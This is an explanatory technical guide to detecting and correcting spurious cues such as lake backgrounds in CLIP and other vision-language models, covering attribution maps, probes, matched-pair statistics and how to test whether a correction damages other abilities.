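Matched pairs use pictures more efficiently because each picture serves as its own comparison. Let *b* be the number of cue pairs in which the model answers "yes" only with the cue, and *c* the number in which it answers "yes" only without the cue. The effect of the cue and its standard error are

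$$\text{effect}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the invented example, suppose that before training the model answers "yes" only with the lake for 27 of the 100 ducks, and only without it for 2. The effect is 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 16 to 34. After training, these counts are 10 and 4, so the effect is 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13. The association has clearly weakened, but this test can't show that it is gone, since an effect half as large as the original is still plausible.

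These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Ten edits of one photograph all show the same duck, so they provide less information than edits of ten photographs. Qi and Wang allow for this by resampling whole groups of related images when they compute their intervals. The same method works here if all versions of a photograph are resampled together.

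## Checking which image regions and features the model uses

Two models can give the same answers on a set of test pictures while using different parts of them. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pacifiers and water bottles, the model trained with ordinary classification and the one trained with their own loss both reached 96.2% worst-group accuracy. One might recognise a pacifier by its teat and ring, and the other by the plain background of a product photograph. Testing both on matched pairs of pictures would reveal this difference only if someone had thought to change the right cue.

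An attribution map doesn't require that guess, because it covers every part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed that such maps can contain information that the answers don't. They showed 54 people maps from two image classifiers and asked which classifier seemed more reliable. They used only pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured the more accurate classifier, the average was 1.27.

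### How GradCAM works

GradCAM starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the picture one feature is active. The user picks an output *y*, such as the similarity between the picture and the caption "a photo of a waterbird". GradCAM then computes how much *y* would change if each cell of grid *A<sup>k</sup>* increased slightly, and averages this over the grid's *Z* cells to get a weight for the feature:

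$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

$$M=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose one feature has an activity of 0.9 on the duck and 0.1 on the lake, and another has 0.2 on the duck and 0.8 on the lake. If their weights are 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, the map's value is 0.50 on the duck and 0.25 on the lake. Software then stretches the grid over the picture. The result is coarse because the grids in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had only 14 × 14 cells.

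The output can be anything with a gradient, including the probability of a word, so the method also works on models that answer in words. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked an early model of this kind for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the hydrant's red base and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

The researchers also used the maps to find a spurious association. They had trained a classifier on 250 image-search results each for "doctor" and "nurse", and it was only 82% accurate at test time. The maps highlighted faces and hair, which raised the suspicion that the classifier was relying on gender. A count showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the training set the same size, and the retrained classifier reached 90% on a more balanced test. Most of the evidence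 for the association came from the count and the retraining rather than the maps.

### The adjusted intersection-over-union score

Looking at a few maps invites picking the ones that fit, so Yang and colleagues score them against a box drawn around the object. With *M<sub>c</sub>* for the map's value in cell *c* and *B<sub>c</sub>* for the box's (1 inside, 0 outside), the overlap is

$$\text{IoU}(M,B)=\frac{\sum_c\min(M_c,B_c)}{\sum_c\max(M_c,B_c)}$$

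The adjusted score compares the overlap for the true class *y* with the largest overlap for any other class:

$$\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\neq y}\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B)}$$

Here is an invented example with six cells, in which a waterbird fills the middle column:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad M_{\text{waterbird}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8&0.1\\0.5&0.6&0.3\end{pmatrix}\quad M_{\text{landbird}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.4&0.1\\0&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

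For the "waterbird" map, the smaller values add up to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The larger values add up to 2 inside the box and 1.1 outside it, so the overlap is 1.4/3.1 = 0.45. The overlap for "landbird" is 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. The adjusted score is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64.

The score depends more on the comparison between classes than on whether the map avoids the background. Suppose the "waterbird" map has a value of 0.2 in each bird cell and 0.8 in each of the four lake cells. Its overlap is only 0.4/5.2 = 0.077, but if the overlap for "landbird" is 0.02, the adjusted score is 0.79. This is higher than the score in the first example, although most of the map is now on the lake. If the maps for both classes cover the bird perfectly and nothing else, the score is 0.5.

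#### What the score showed

On the pacifier task, the two models that tied at 96.2% had different map scores on the worst group, 0.454 after ordinary training and 0.645 with the loss of Yang and colleagues. So the models probably differ internally. In a single picture, a score of 0.454 would mean that the "water bottle" map covers the pacifier slightly better than the "pacifier" map does. But if the worst group is the pacifiers without a baby, as it was for the original CLIP, these pictures contain no baby for the models to rely on. The average scores over all the pictures, including those with babies, differed less (0.661 after ordinary training and 0.720 with the loss of Yang and colleagues).

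The contrast on Waterbirds seems stronger. With a ResNet-50 encoder, plain fine-tuning with the CLIP loss had an accuracy of 77.1% on its worst group, landbirds on water, and a map score of 0.128 on that group. The version of the new loss that uses cue labels had almost the same accuracy, 77.5%, but a map score of 0.587. Yang and colleagues conclude that their model is more often right for the right reasons, but their scores for all four groups suggest a different reading.

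| Training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| Ordinary classification training | 0.187 | 0.139 | 0.920 | 0.919 |
| Group DRO | 0.219 | 0.274 | 0.800 | 0.741 |
| CLIP loss only | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.929 | 0.885 |
| New loss, text cue term | 0.460 | 0.499 | 0.788 | 0.764 |
| New loss, image cue term | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.714 | 0.715 |

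After plain fine-tuning, the score is even lower for landbirds on land, where the background gives the right answer. In every row, changing the background moves the score by less than 0.06, while changing the kind of bird moves it by up to 0.8. The score is therefore low mainly because the "waterbird" map covers any bird better than the "landbird" map does, not because of the water. A model with two classes can distinguish the birds perfectly well by looking for signs of a waterbird and answering "landbird" when it finds none, and doing so could produce this pattern.

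The differences were also much smaller with the larger vision transformer. On its worst group, waterbirds on land, the map scores were 0.697 for plain fine-tuning and 0.711 and 0.709 for the two versions of the new loss. Group DRO had the lowest map score, 0.644, but the highest worst-group accuracy of the fine-tuned models. It also had the lowest map score (0.205) and the highest worst-group accuracy (76%) on can openers, so map scores evidently can't replace testing the model's answers.

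### Cluster-based Concept Importance

GradCAM uses gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi instead hide whole image regions from CLIP and measure the effect. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), uses K-means to group image patches with similar vision transformer embeddings, usually into seven clusters. One cluster might cover the duck, another the lake and a third the reeds.

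CCI then hides one cluster at a time by blocking the attention that other parts of the network pay to its patches. If *s* is the similarity between the full picture and a caption, and *s<sub>k</sub>* the similarity with cluster *k* hidden, the cluster's weight in the map is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j(s-s_j)}$$

Suppose the image's similarity to "waterbird" is 0.30. It falls to 0.22 without the duck and to 0.26 without the lake, and stays the same without the reeds. Dividing each drop by the total of 0.12 gives the duck a weight of 0.67, the lake 0.33 and the reeds 0. Because the weights always add up to one, a model in which every drop is ten times smaller has the same map. Comparisons of a model before and after correction should therefore use the drops themselves.

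*Concept Regions Matter* describes the blocking as happening in every layer of the network, but its supplement describes it as happening only in the final block. The difference matters for spurious cues because earlier layers mix information between patches. By the final block, some information about the lake may already be in the duck's patches, so hiding the lake would not remove it.

#### Faithfulness

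A map is faithful if the regions it highlights really do affect the output. Agarwal and colleagues test this by deletion, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and tracks how fast accuracy falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first. Each test is summarised by the area under its accuracy curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. These are results for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder:

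| Method | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | COCO image search, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.355 |
| GradCAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.350 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.267 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.106 |

CCI did best on all three tests, and Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method adapted to CLIP, came second. GradCAM did only slightly better than the network's raw attention weights, which is another reason to be cautious about map scores based on GradCAM.

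The supplement provides two weaker kinds of support. In a study with 41 people, participants preferred CCI's maps in 91.2% of comparisons. However, they were choosing the map that best highlighted the features of the class, and a faithful map of a biased model should sometimes highlight features that don't belong to the class. On misclassified Waterbirds pictures, CCI put more weight on the background than an earlier method did (0.164 against 0.042), which is an advantage only if the background caused those errors.

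#### How often CLIP's errors come from the background

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's errors. They made a map for the wrong class CLIP had chosen and checked whether it overlapped more with a foreground mask or a background mask. On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the animals in common surroundings and 46.6% of those in uncommon ones. The background accounted for 6.2% of the errors in the first set and 7.3% in the second, while confusion between similar-looking species accounted for about 60% of errors.

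They conclude that a fall in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background. Their figures do support this, since background errors rose only from about 2.0 to 3.4 per 100 pictures while all errors rose by 14.5. But the method probably undercounts spurious associations, for three reasons:

- It looks only at errors. Agarwal and colleagues themselves show a water ouzel that CLIP recognised by the surrounding water, and a correct answer of this kind doesn't enter the count.
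- The foreground mask includes every prominent object. If CLIP relied on a baby to report a pacifier, the error would count as foreground-driven.
- The overlap measure can favour the smaller mask. Suppose a duck covers 60 of 196 patches and the map highlights 20 patches of duck and 30 of lake. The overlap is 20/90 = 0.22 with the foreground and 30/156 = 0.19 with the background, so the error counts as foreground-driven although most of the highlighted patches show the lake.

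Background errors were more common on COVAR, a set of 396,000 pictures that Agarwal and colleagues made by editing photographs of 33 kinds of object. Moving the objects to 20 new backgrounds lowered CLIP's accuracy by 24 points on average, and the background accounted for 15.6% of the errors. Shrinking the objects as well raised this share to 33.9% and lowered accuracy to 25%, so background errors rose from 7 or 8 per 100 pictures to about 25. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track but called a smaller version of it a freight car.

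Larger models still had the problem. For ViT-bigG, the biggest one tested, 32.7% of errors on small objects were attributed to the background. Among models trained on the same data, this share was 30.5% for one with 16 × 16-pixel patches and 50.7% for one with 32 × 32-pixel patches. A test for a spurious association should therefore include small objects, because a correction that works for large objects may fail on small ones.

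### How a map can mislead

A map can put most of its weight on the object even when the cue decides the answer. Suppose the bird adds 0.20 to a picture's similarity to both "waterbird" and "landbird", because both captions mention a bird. The lake adds 0.05 to "waterbird" and nothing to "landbird". A map for "waterbird" then puts 80% of its weight on the bird, but the lake alone makes the model choose "waterbird". Computing the map for the difference between the two similarities fixes this, and both GradCAM and CCI allow it.

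An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues illustrates the same limit. They changed the pixels of a picture of a cat and a dog until a classifier was more than 99.99% certain it showed an airliner. GradCAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still covered the two animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means a map can locate an object that has almost no influence on the answer. They also compared GradCAM maps with the effect of covering each patch of the picture. The rank correlation was only 0.254, though it was higher than for the three earlier methods they tested.

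#### Spurious cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested maps on image classifiers trained with planted cues. In hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted the model as relying on the cue if it switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time. Comparison models switched less than 10% of the time.

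The researchers tested four methods that compute maps from the gradients of individual pixels, but not GradCAM. They compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score of 1 for identical images. These are the results for dogs:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
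| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost equally whether or not the model used it. On hand X-rays, the two columns differed more (0.65–0.81 and 0.46–0.61). None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

Someone looking for an unknown cue may have only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues report that maps of such pictures gave no useful warning. Their figures are less clear, because on hand X-rays three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two models (0.35–0.39). Still, someone who noticed that the maps differed wouldn't know from this to look for a hospital tag.

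They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For models with a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so participants doubted these models but did not reject them. When participants knew which cues to look for, the median rating was still 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests for a named concept.

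So a map is more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it on pictures that contain the suspected cue, for the class linked to that cue. For a corrected CLIP, this means making "waterbird" maps of landbirds on lakes. Because the maps can give false alarms, it also helps to compare them with maps from a model known to ignore the background.

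#### Masked pictures are unlike training pictures

Hiding part of an image can itself change a model's output, as Jain and colleagues found with blacked-out pixels. CCI avoids blank patches by blocking attention, but the deletion test used to judge it fills the removed pixels with noise, so accuracy may fall partly because the image looks strange. CCI also highlights connected regions, and noise over a whole region may do more damage than the same amount scattered across the image. Deleting random regions of the same size and shape would show how much of the fall comes from the noise.

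### Probing for the cue in the embedding

A probe is a small classifier like the linear test of frozen features, but trained to detect the cue instead of the concept. If it can tell lakes from forests in new pictures, the embedding contains that information. Its training pictures should be balanced across the four groups. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird matches the background 95% of the time, so a probe that had learned only to tell the types of bird apart would seem to detect water with 95% accuracy.

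Even if a probe detects a cue perfectly, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose an image embedding has two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. Let *d* be the waterbird caption's embedding minus the landbird caption's. The model chooses "waterbird" when the image embedding's inner product with *d* is positive. If *d* is (0.5, 1) before correction, a waterbird on land, (1, −1), scores −0.5, and the model classifies it as a landbird. If training changes *d* to (1, 0), the same picture scores 1, and the model classifies it correctly. In both cases, a probe can predict the background from the second number with 100% accuracy.

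TCAV adds the missing step. It trains a linear probe for the concept, takes the direction θ that the probe found, and measures how much the class score changes when the model's features *h* move in that direction:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\nabla_h\,y(h)\cdot\theta$$

For the final embedding of a dual encoder, with the difference between the captions as the score, the sensitivity is *d* · θ. In the example, θ is (0, 1), so the sensitivity falls from 1 to 0 although the probe's accuracy stays the same. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, and gave no false alarms for models that ignored the cues. It worked only when they tested for the planted cue itself. Rankings of ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, didn't differ significantly between models that relied on the cues and models that ignored them.

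CLIP's similarity to the word "water" is a poor substitute for a trained probe. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so a close-up of a cat's face scores for "tail" even though no tail is visible. A waterbird in a forest could score for "water" in the same way. Their method classifies images from such scores and can remove a concept by setting all its weights to zero. The cue is still in CLIP's embedding, though, and because the scores overlap, it could still partly influence the prediction through related concepts such as "boat" or "beach".

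As with the linear test for the concept, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a more complex classifier might still detect it. A correction also doesn't have to make the probe fail, since a general-purpose model should still be able to recognise a lake.

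## What the correction can damage

Fine-tuning that stops a model from relying on the lake to recognise a duck may also make it worse in other ways. Four kinds of damage need separate tests, because each can occur without the others.

| Damage | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy on ordinary images | More errors where concept and cue appear together as usual | The model misses a duck on a lake that it used to recognise |
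| Refusal to use helpful context | More errors on small, blurred or half-hidden objects | The model rejects a distant duck, although the lake makes a duck likely |
| Greater reliance on another cue | More errors when a second cue misleads | The model now misses ducks without reeds |
| Lost ability on unrelated tasks | Lower scores on tasks that the training didn't target | CLIP can no longer name an ocean, as happened after BAP |

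Worst-group accuracy can hide the first kind. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, CLIP's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.8% before training. PURGE-M and PURGE-H reached almost the same worst-group accuracy (79.6% and 79.3%), but average accuracy was 90.9% with PURGE-M and 86.3% with PURGE-H. It fell to 83.5% with PURGE-D. All three used the same unlearning objective, so the differences came from the choice of training pictures.

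### The SpuriVerse fine-tuning experiment

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* measures the damage from a correction in two models that answer in words, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers set aside 10% of the associations for choosing the best version of each model and used the rest for training and testing. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the associations. In each run, they trained LoRA matrices in both the image encoder and the language model for up to ten passes through the training data.

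They compared four training sets. The first had about 87 original photographs containing a misleading cue, and the second had about 870 generated images containing such a cue. The third had about 870 ordinary questions, drawn at random from the test sets that supplied the photographs. The fourth combined the generated images with the ordinary questions. In the table, "unseen" is accuracy on original photographs whose misleading associations were absent from training, and "ordinary" is accuracy on ordinary questions.

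| Training set | Llama, unseen | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original photographs with a cue | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with a cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

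In the control condition (second row), training on ordinary questions lowered each model's accuracy on new ordinary questions by about two points or less, so fine-tuning by itself explains little of the 14-point loss in Qwen or the 17-point loss in Llama. The control training also raised Llama's accuracy on the unseen associations by 7 points, so some of Llama's improvement probably came from practice with the question format.

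The style of the generated images may have caused part of the loss, but not all of it, because Llama lost 7 points after training on real photographs alone. With the same training, Qwen lost nothing and still gained 10 points on unseen associations, although each test set had only about 25 photographs.

Adding ordinary questions recovered about half of the lost accuracy in both models. Qwen kept 69% of its gain on unseen associations and Llama kept 77%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often misleading cues occur in use. If they occur in a share π of the questions, the correction raises overall accuracy only when

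$$\pi>\frac{\text{loss on ordinary questions}}{\text{gain on misleading questions}+\text{loss on ordinary questions}}$$

The correction improves Qwen's overall performance only if the share of questions with a misleading cue exceeds 14.0/(43.2 + 14.0) = 24% after training on generated images alone, or 19% after training on the combined set. For Llama, the thresholds are 30% and 23%. When the researchers collected their data, they traced errors to a misleading cue on only 194 of 55,911 questions (0.35%). They examined only GPT-4o's errors, so the share for another model may be higher, but it would have to be more than fifty times as high to reach 19%. The correction would therefore make Qwen worse overall on questions like these, though it could still be worthwhile if an error caused by a cue does much more harm than an ordinary one.

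#### As the share of cue images grows

In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of training associations represented by cue images from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They filled the rest of the training set with ordinary questions, so its size stayed the same. In both models, as the share of cue images rose, accuracy increased on unseen associations but fell on ordinary questions.

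Each step on this curve adds cue images and removes ordinary questions, so the curve doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The combined set in the main experiment helps separate them because it contains every cue image and an equal number of ordinary questions. About half of the loss remained with that set, so a shortage of ordinary examples is only part of the cause.

#### Looking at the whole scene or distrusting the obvious answer

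The researchers suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene. That should help with ordinary questions too, so the drop in accuracy on those questions seems to fit better with a habit of rejecting likely answers. But the researchers also suggest that models normally owe part of their accuracy to spurious cues. A model that stopped using them would do worse on ordinary questions even if it had not learned to reject likely answers.

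A better test would include pictures in which the cue suggests the right answer. Suppose the question is whether the weather is sunny or rainy:

| Picture | A model that uses the whole scene answers | A model that rejects the obvious answer says |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in bright sunshine | Sunny | Sunny |
| Umbrella in heavy rain | Rainy | Sunny |
| Bright sunshine, no umbrella | Sunny | Possibly rainy |

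The first picture resembles the cue images in SpuriVerse and can't separate the two readings, but the second can because the rain is visible. The researchers already had pictures of the third kind, but they don't report how the fine-tuned models did on them.

The correction can make a model ignore helpful context, such as an umbrella when the rain itself is hard to see. Pictures of umbrellas in barely visible drizzle would test for this. A model that recognises heavy rain but has become much worse at recognising drizzle has probably stopped using the umbrella as evidence.

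### When one correction exposes another cue

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, examined what happens when training images contain several misleading cues. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and another object side by side onto a background. City cars, such as sedans, usually appear in city scenes with city objects, for example in an alley with a fire hydrant. Country cars, such as trucks, usually appear in rural scenes with rural objects, for example on a forest road with a cow.

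The two cues, background and object, each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The worst group is usually one in which neither matches, so worst-group accuracy doesn't show which cue is causing the errors. Li and colleagues instead report how far accuracy falls below the overall average when only the background is mismatched, when only the object is, and when both are.

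"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma: Shortcuts Come in Multiples Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others" (Li et al., 2023) reports that when images contained two spurious cues, many correction methods reduced a model's reliance on one but increased its reliance on the other. To avoid this, the paper proposes a method that uses a separate kind of altered image for each known cue.

They also found an unexpected cue in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the validation pictures, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on cartons also rose with the watermark, by 12 to 16 points.

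Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for one trained on stylised pictures, which make texture less useful. Correcting one cue seems to have strengthened another, but the evidence is weak because the validation set has only 50 cartons, so the 12-point difference is six pictures. Across all classes, the watermark hurt the stylised model less, lowering its accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary model.

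#### Why a group can get worse

A second cue can do more harm after a correction even if the model gives it no more weight than before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this in a simplified model that adds up the evidence for the right answer. The object adds to the total, and each cue adds to it when it matches the object and subtracts from it when it misleads. The model is right when the total is above zero.

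Suppose the car contributes 1.5, the background 2.0 and the object beside the car 1.8. A correction then reduces the background's contribution to zero.

| Image | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.8 = 5.3 | 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.5 − 2.0 + 1.8 = 1.3 | 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3 |
| Only the object misleads | 1.5 + 2.0 − 1.8 = 1.7 | 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 |
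| Both cues mislead | 1.5 − 2.0 − 1.8 = −2.3 | 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 |

The model gets the third kind of image right before the correction and wrong afterwards, although the object's contribution is still 1.8. This happens because the background no longer compensates for the misleading object. So a wider accuracy gap for the second cue doesn't prove that the model relies on it more than before.

The total for the worst kind of image still improved, from −2.3 to −0.3. Alavi proves that neutralising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. The model gets every group right once the object contributes more than the remaining cues combined, so a correction may not need to remove every weak cue.

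#### What later experiments found

Alavi tested the explanation on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. The training pictures were edited versions in which the background, the watermark or both no longer predicted the bird. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs:

| Cue neutralised | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
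|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Neutralising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points but made the model 5.7 points worse on birds with a misleading background. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would have hidden that loss. In CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, the average changes were in the predicted directions, both after fine-tuning and with a linear classifier on its features.

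The UrbanCars pattern also appeared in a new set of runs. A method that gives more weight to images an earlier model misclassified closed the gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. Training on exact edits of both cues closed all three gaps and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%.

A harder experiment shows that removing helpful context can lower accuracy. Alavi added four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, to small pictures of cats and dogs. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on images with the usual cues, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. Worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 70.9% when training neutralised all four cues. But some groups whose misleading cues were already neutralised lost 8.5 points as training covered more cues, mostly when the last cue was added. In these pictures the animal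 was hard to recognise, and the model had been getting the right answer from a cue that matched the animal.

These findings need independent confirmation. The work is a preprint by one author, who discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, design and run the experiments, and draft the text. Most of its image experiments use ordinary classifiers. *MiMu* (2025) also raises the possibility that a weak cue can make a model rely less on a strong one, and describes the interactions between cues as unknown.

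Testing more known cues doesn't fully solve the problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests confirm only that a model avoids those cues, and that removing those cues can lead it to use unknown ones. New photographs from the place where the model will be used are the best protection, because they may contain cues that nobody has listed.

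### Answers that turned from right to wrong

The PURGE researchers counted how individual answers changed between the original LLaVA-1.6 and the version trained with PURGE-M and negative preference optimisation.

| Test | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right to wrong, share of all questions | Right to wrong, share of answers right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 2,400 | 464 | 18 | 0.75% | 1.3% |
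| POPE | 4,000 | 940 | 12 | 0.30% | 0.4% |
| AMBER | 4,000 | 1,342 | 14 | 0.35% | 0.7% |

The last column is a fairer measure of damage because training can only damage answers that the model originally got right. This matters most on AMBER, where the original model answered only 48.6% of the sample correctly. It had an F1 score of 87.0 on the full test's yes-or-no questions, so the sample may have contained unusually few such answers.

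According to the researchers, the new errors mainly involve small, distant, largely hidden or ambiguous objects. Context helps most with such objects, so the errors may be a mild form of the second kind of damage. The published examples can't confirm this, because they show pictures that both versions of the model got wrong.

Two of the counts also fit poorly with other results in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*. The count for MM-SpuBench depends on the doubtful accuracy of 78.3%. If the 71.9% in the main results is correct and 464 answers improved, then 171 answers must have got worse, or 7.1% of the questions instead of 0.75%.

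On the adversarial part of POPE, the trained model falsely reported 5.7% of the absent objects, and all of these errors were new. A sample of 4,000 questions drawn evenly from POPE's three parts would include about 667 adversarial questions about absent objects, and training should have turned about 38 of those answers from right to wrong. The researchers counted only 12 such changes in the whole sample. The sample may have contained few adversarial questions, but if it didn't, the two results conflict.

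#### Why similar benchmarks can't show wider losses

Even perfectly accurate counts would measure only a narrow range of abilities. All three tests, like PURGE's training questions, are mainly about objects, so training could improve all three scores while making the model worse at reading a street sign or a chart.

The other benchmarks in the paper also measure false reports or spurious cues. The broadest is MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test that includes counting, spatial and commonsense questions, and scores on it rose. None of the paper's benchmarks is designed to measure reading, mathematics or following instructions.

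The correction can damage a narrow ability. Qi and Wang's corrected model, for example, misjudged "on" but not "above". A test can detect damage only if its questions use the affected ability, and they should preferably do so in more than one wording.

### A release check

The same tests should run on the original and corrected models, with the same questions and settings. Someone should write down the acceptable losses before training, since it is easy to excuse a three-point loss after seeing a large improvement on empty lakes. These limits are possible starting points for a model that identifies birds:

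| Test before and after training | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Unedited photographs from all four groups | False alarms on empty lakes below 5%, and recognition on land within 5 points of recognition on water |
| Ordinary pictures from the intended use | Loss below 2 points |
| Small, blurred or half-hidden birds in their usual surroundings | Loss below 5 points |
| Every combination of the two or three strongest cues | No group loses more than 3 points |
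| Unrelated tasks, such as reading text, counting, naming places and describing pictures | Loss below 2 points on each task |

For a dual encoder, the last row should include zero-shot classification of unrelated classes and retrieval of images from captions. The limits should be stricter where errors are dangerous. A model that reads chest X-rays may need a separate limit for each disease, because a small average drop in performance can hide a large drop on a rare disease.

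A small test can miss a serious loss of accuracy, so the limit should apply to the upper end of the loss's plausible range. Suppose that, of 1,500 answers to ordinary questions, 45 turn from right to wrong and 30 turn from wrong to right. The net loss is 15/1,500, or 1.0 point. The standard error, from the formula for matched pairs, is about 0.58 points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.58 = 1.95 points, just within a limit of 2 points. With 300 questions and the same proportions, the upper bound would be about 3.1 points, and the model would fail unless a larger test showed that the loss was small enough.

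It is also worth training a control model for the same number of steps on ordinary examples only, as SpuriVerse did. If the control's performance drops as much as the corrected model's, the cause is probably the fine-tuning settings rather than the images that separate concept from cue.

#### What to change when a test fails

| Result | What to try |
|---|---|
| The correction works well, but many unrelated scores fall slightly | Lower the learning rate, train for fewer passes or reduce the weight of the forget set |
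| One task or type of question gets much worse | Add retain examples of that type, in several wordings |
| The model misses unclear objects in their usual surroundings | Add unclear pictures in which the context supports the right answer |
| A group with another misleading cue gets worse | Add counterexamples for that cue and train on both cues together |
| No setting meets both the target and the limits on damage | Abandon the correction |

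Lowering the strength makes sense only if a weaker correction would still work well. In the PURGE experiments, larger forget sets improved results on MM-SpuBench, but the gains began to level off between 75% and 100% of the full set. A smaller set may therefore keep most of the benefit, although the experiments didn't measure whether it also does less damage elsewhere.

With LoRA, one can reduce the strength without training again by multiplying the added matrices by a number *s* between 0 and 1:

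$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

At *s* = 0 the model is the original, and at *s* = 1 it has the full correction. The model's answers don't necessarily change in proportion to *s*, so each value of *s* needs its own test. These tests should use the validation set, not the images for the release test.

Abandoning the correction is also right if misleading cues are too rare to justify it, or if the cue is useful evidence the model should keep. An instruction may then be enough. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, telling the models to describe and disregard misleading features raised Llama's accuracy on the original photographs from 35.5% to 50.0%. Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (69.6% before and 69.4% after), and Qwen's rose by two points.

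Users could also load the LoRA matrices only for the task that needs them. A shop could use the corrected model to find pacifiers in product photographs and the original for everything else. Damage to unrelated tasks would then matter much less, but the corrected model would still have to pass the tests on pacifiers, including small and half-hidden ones.
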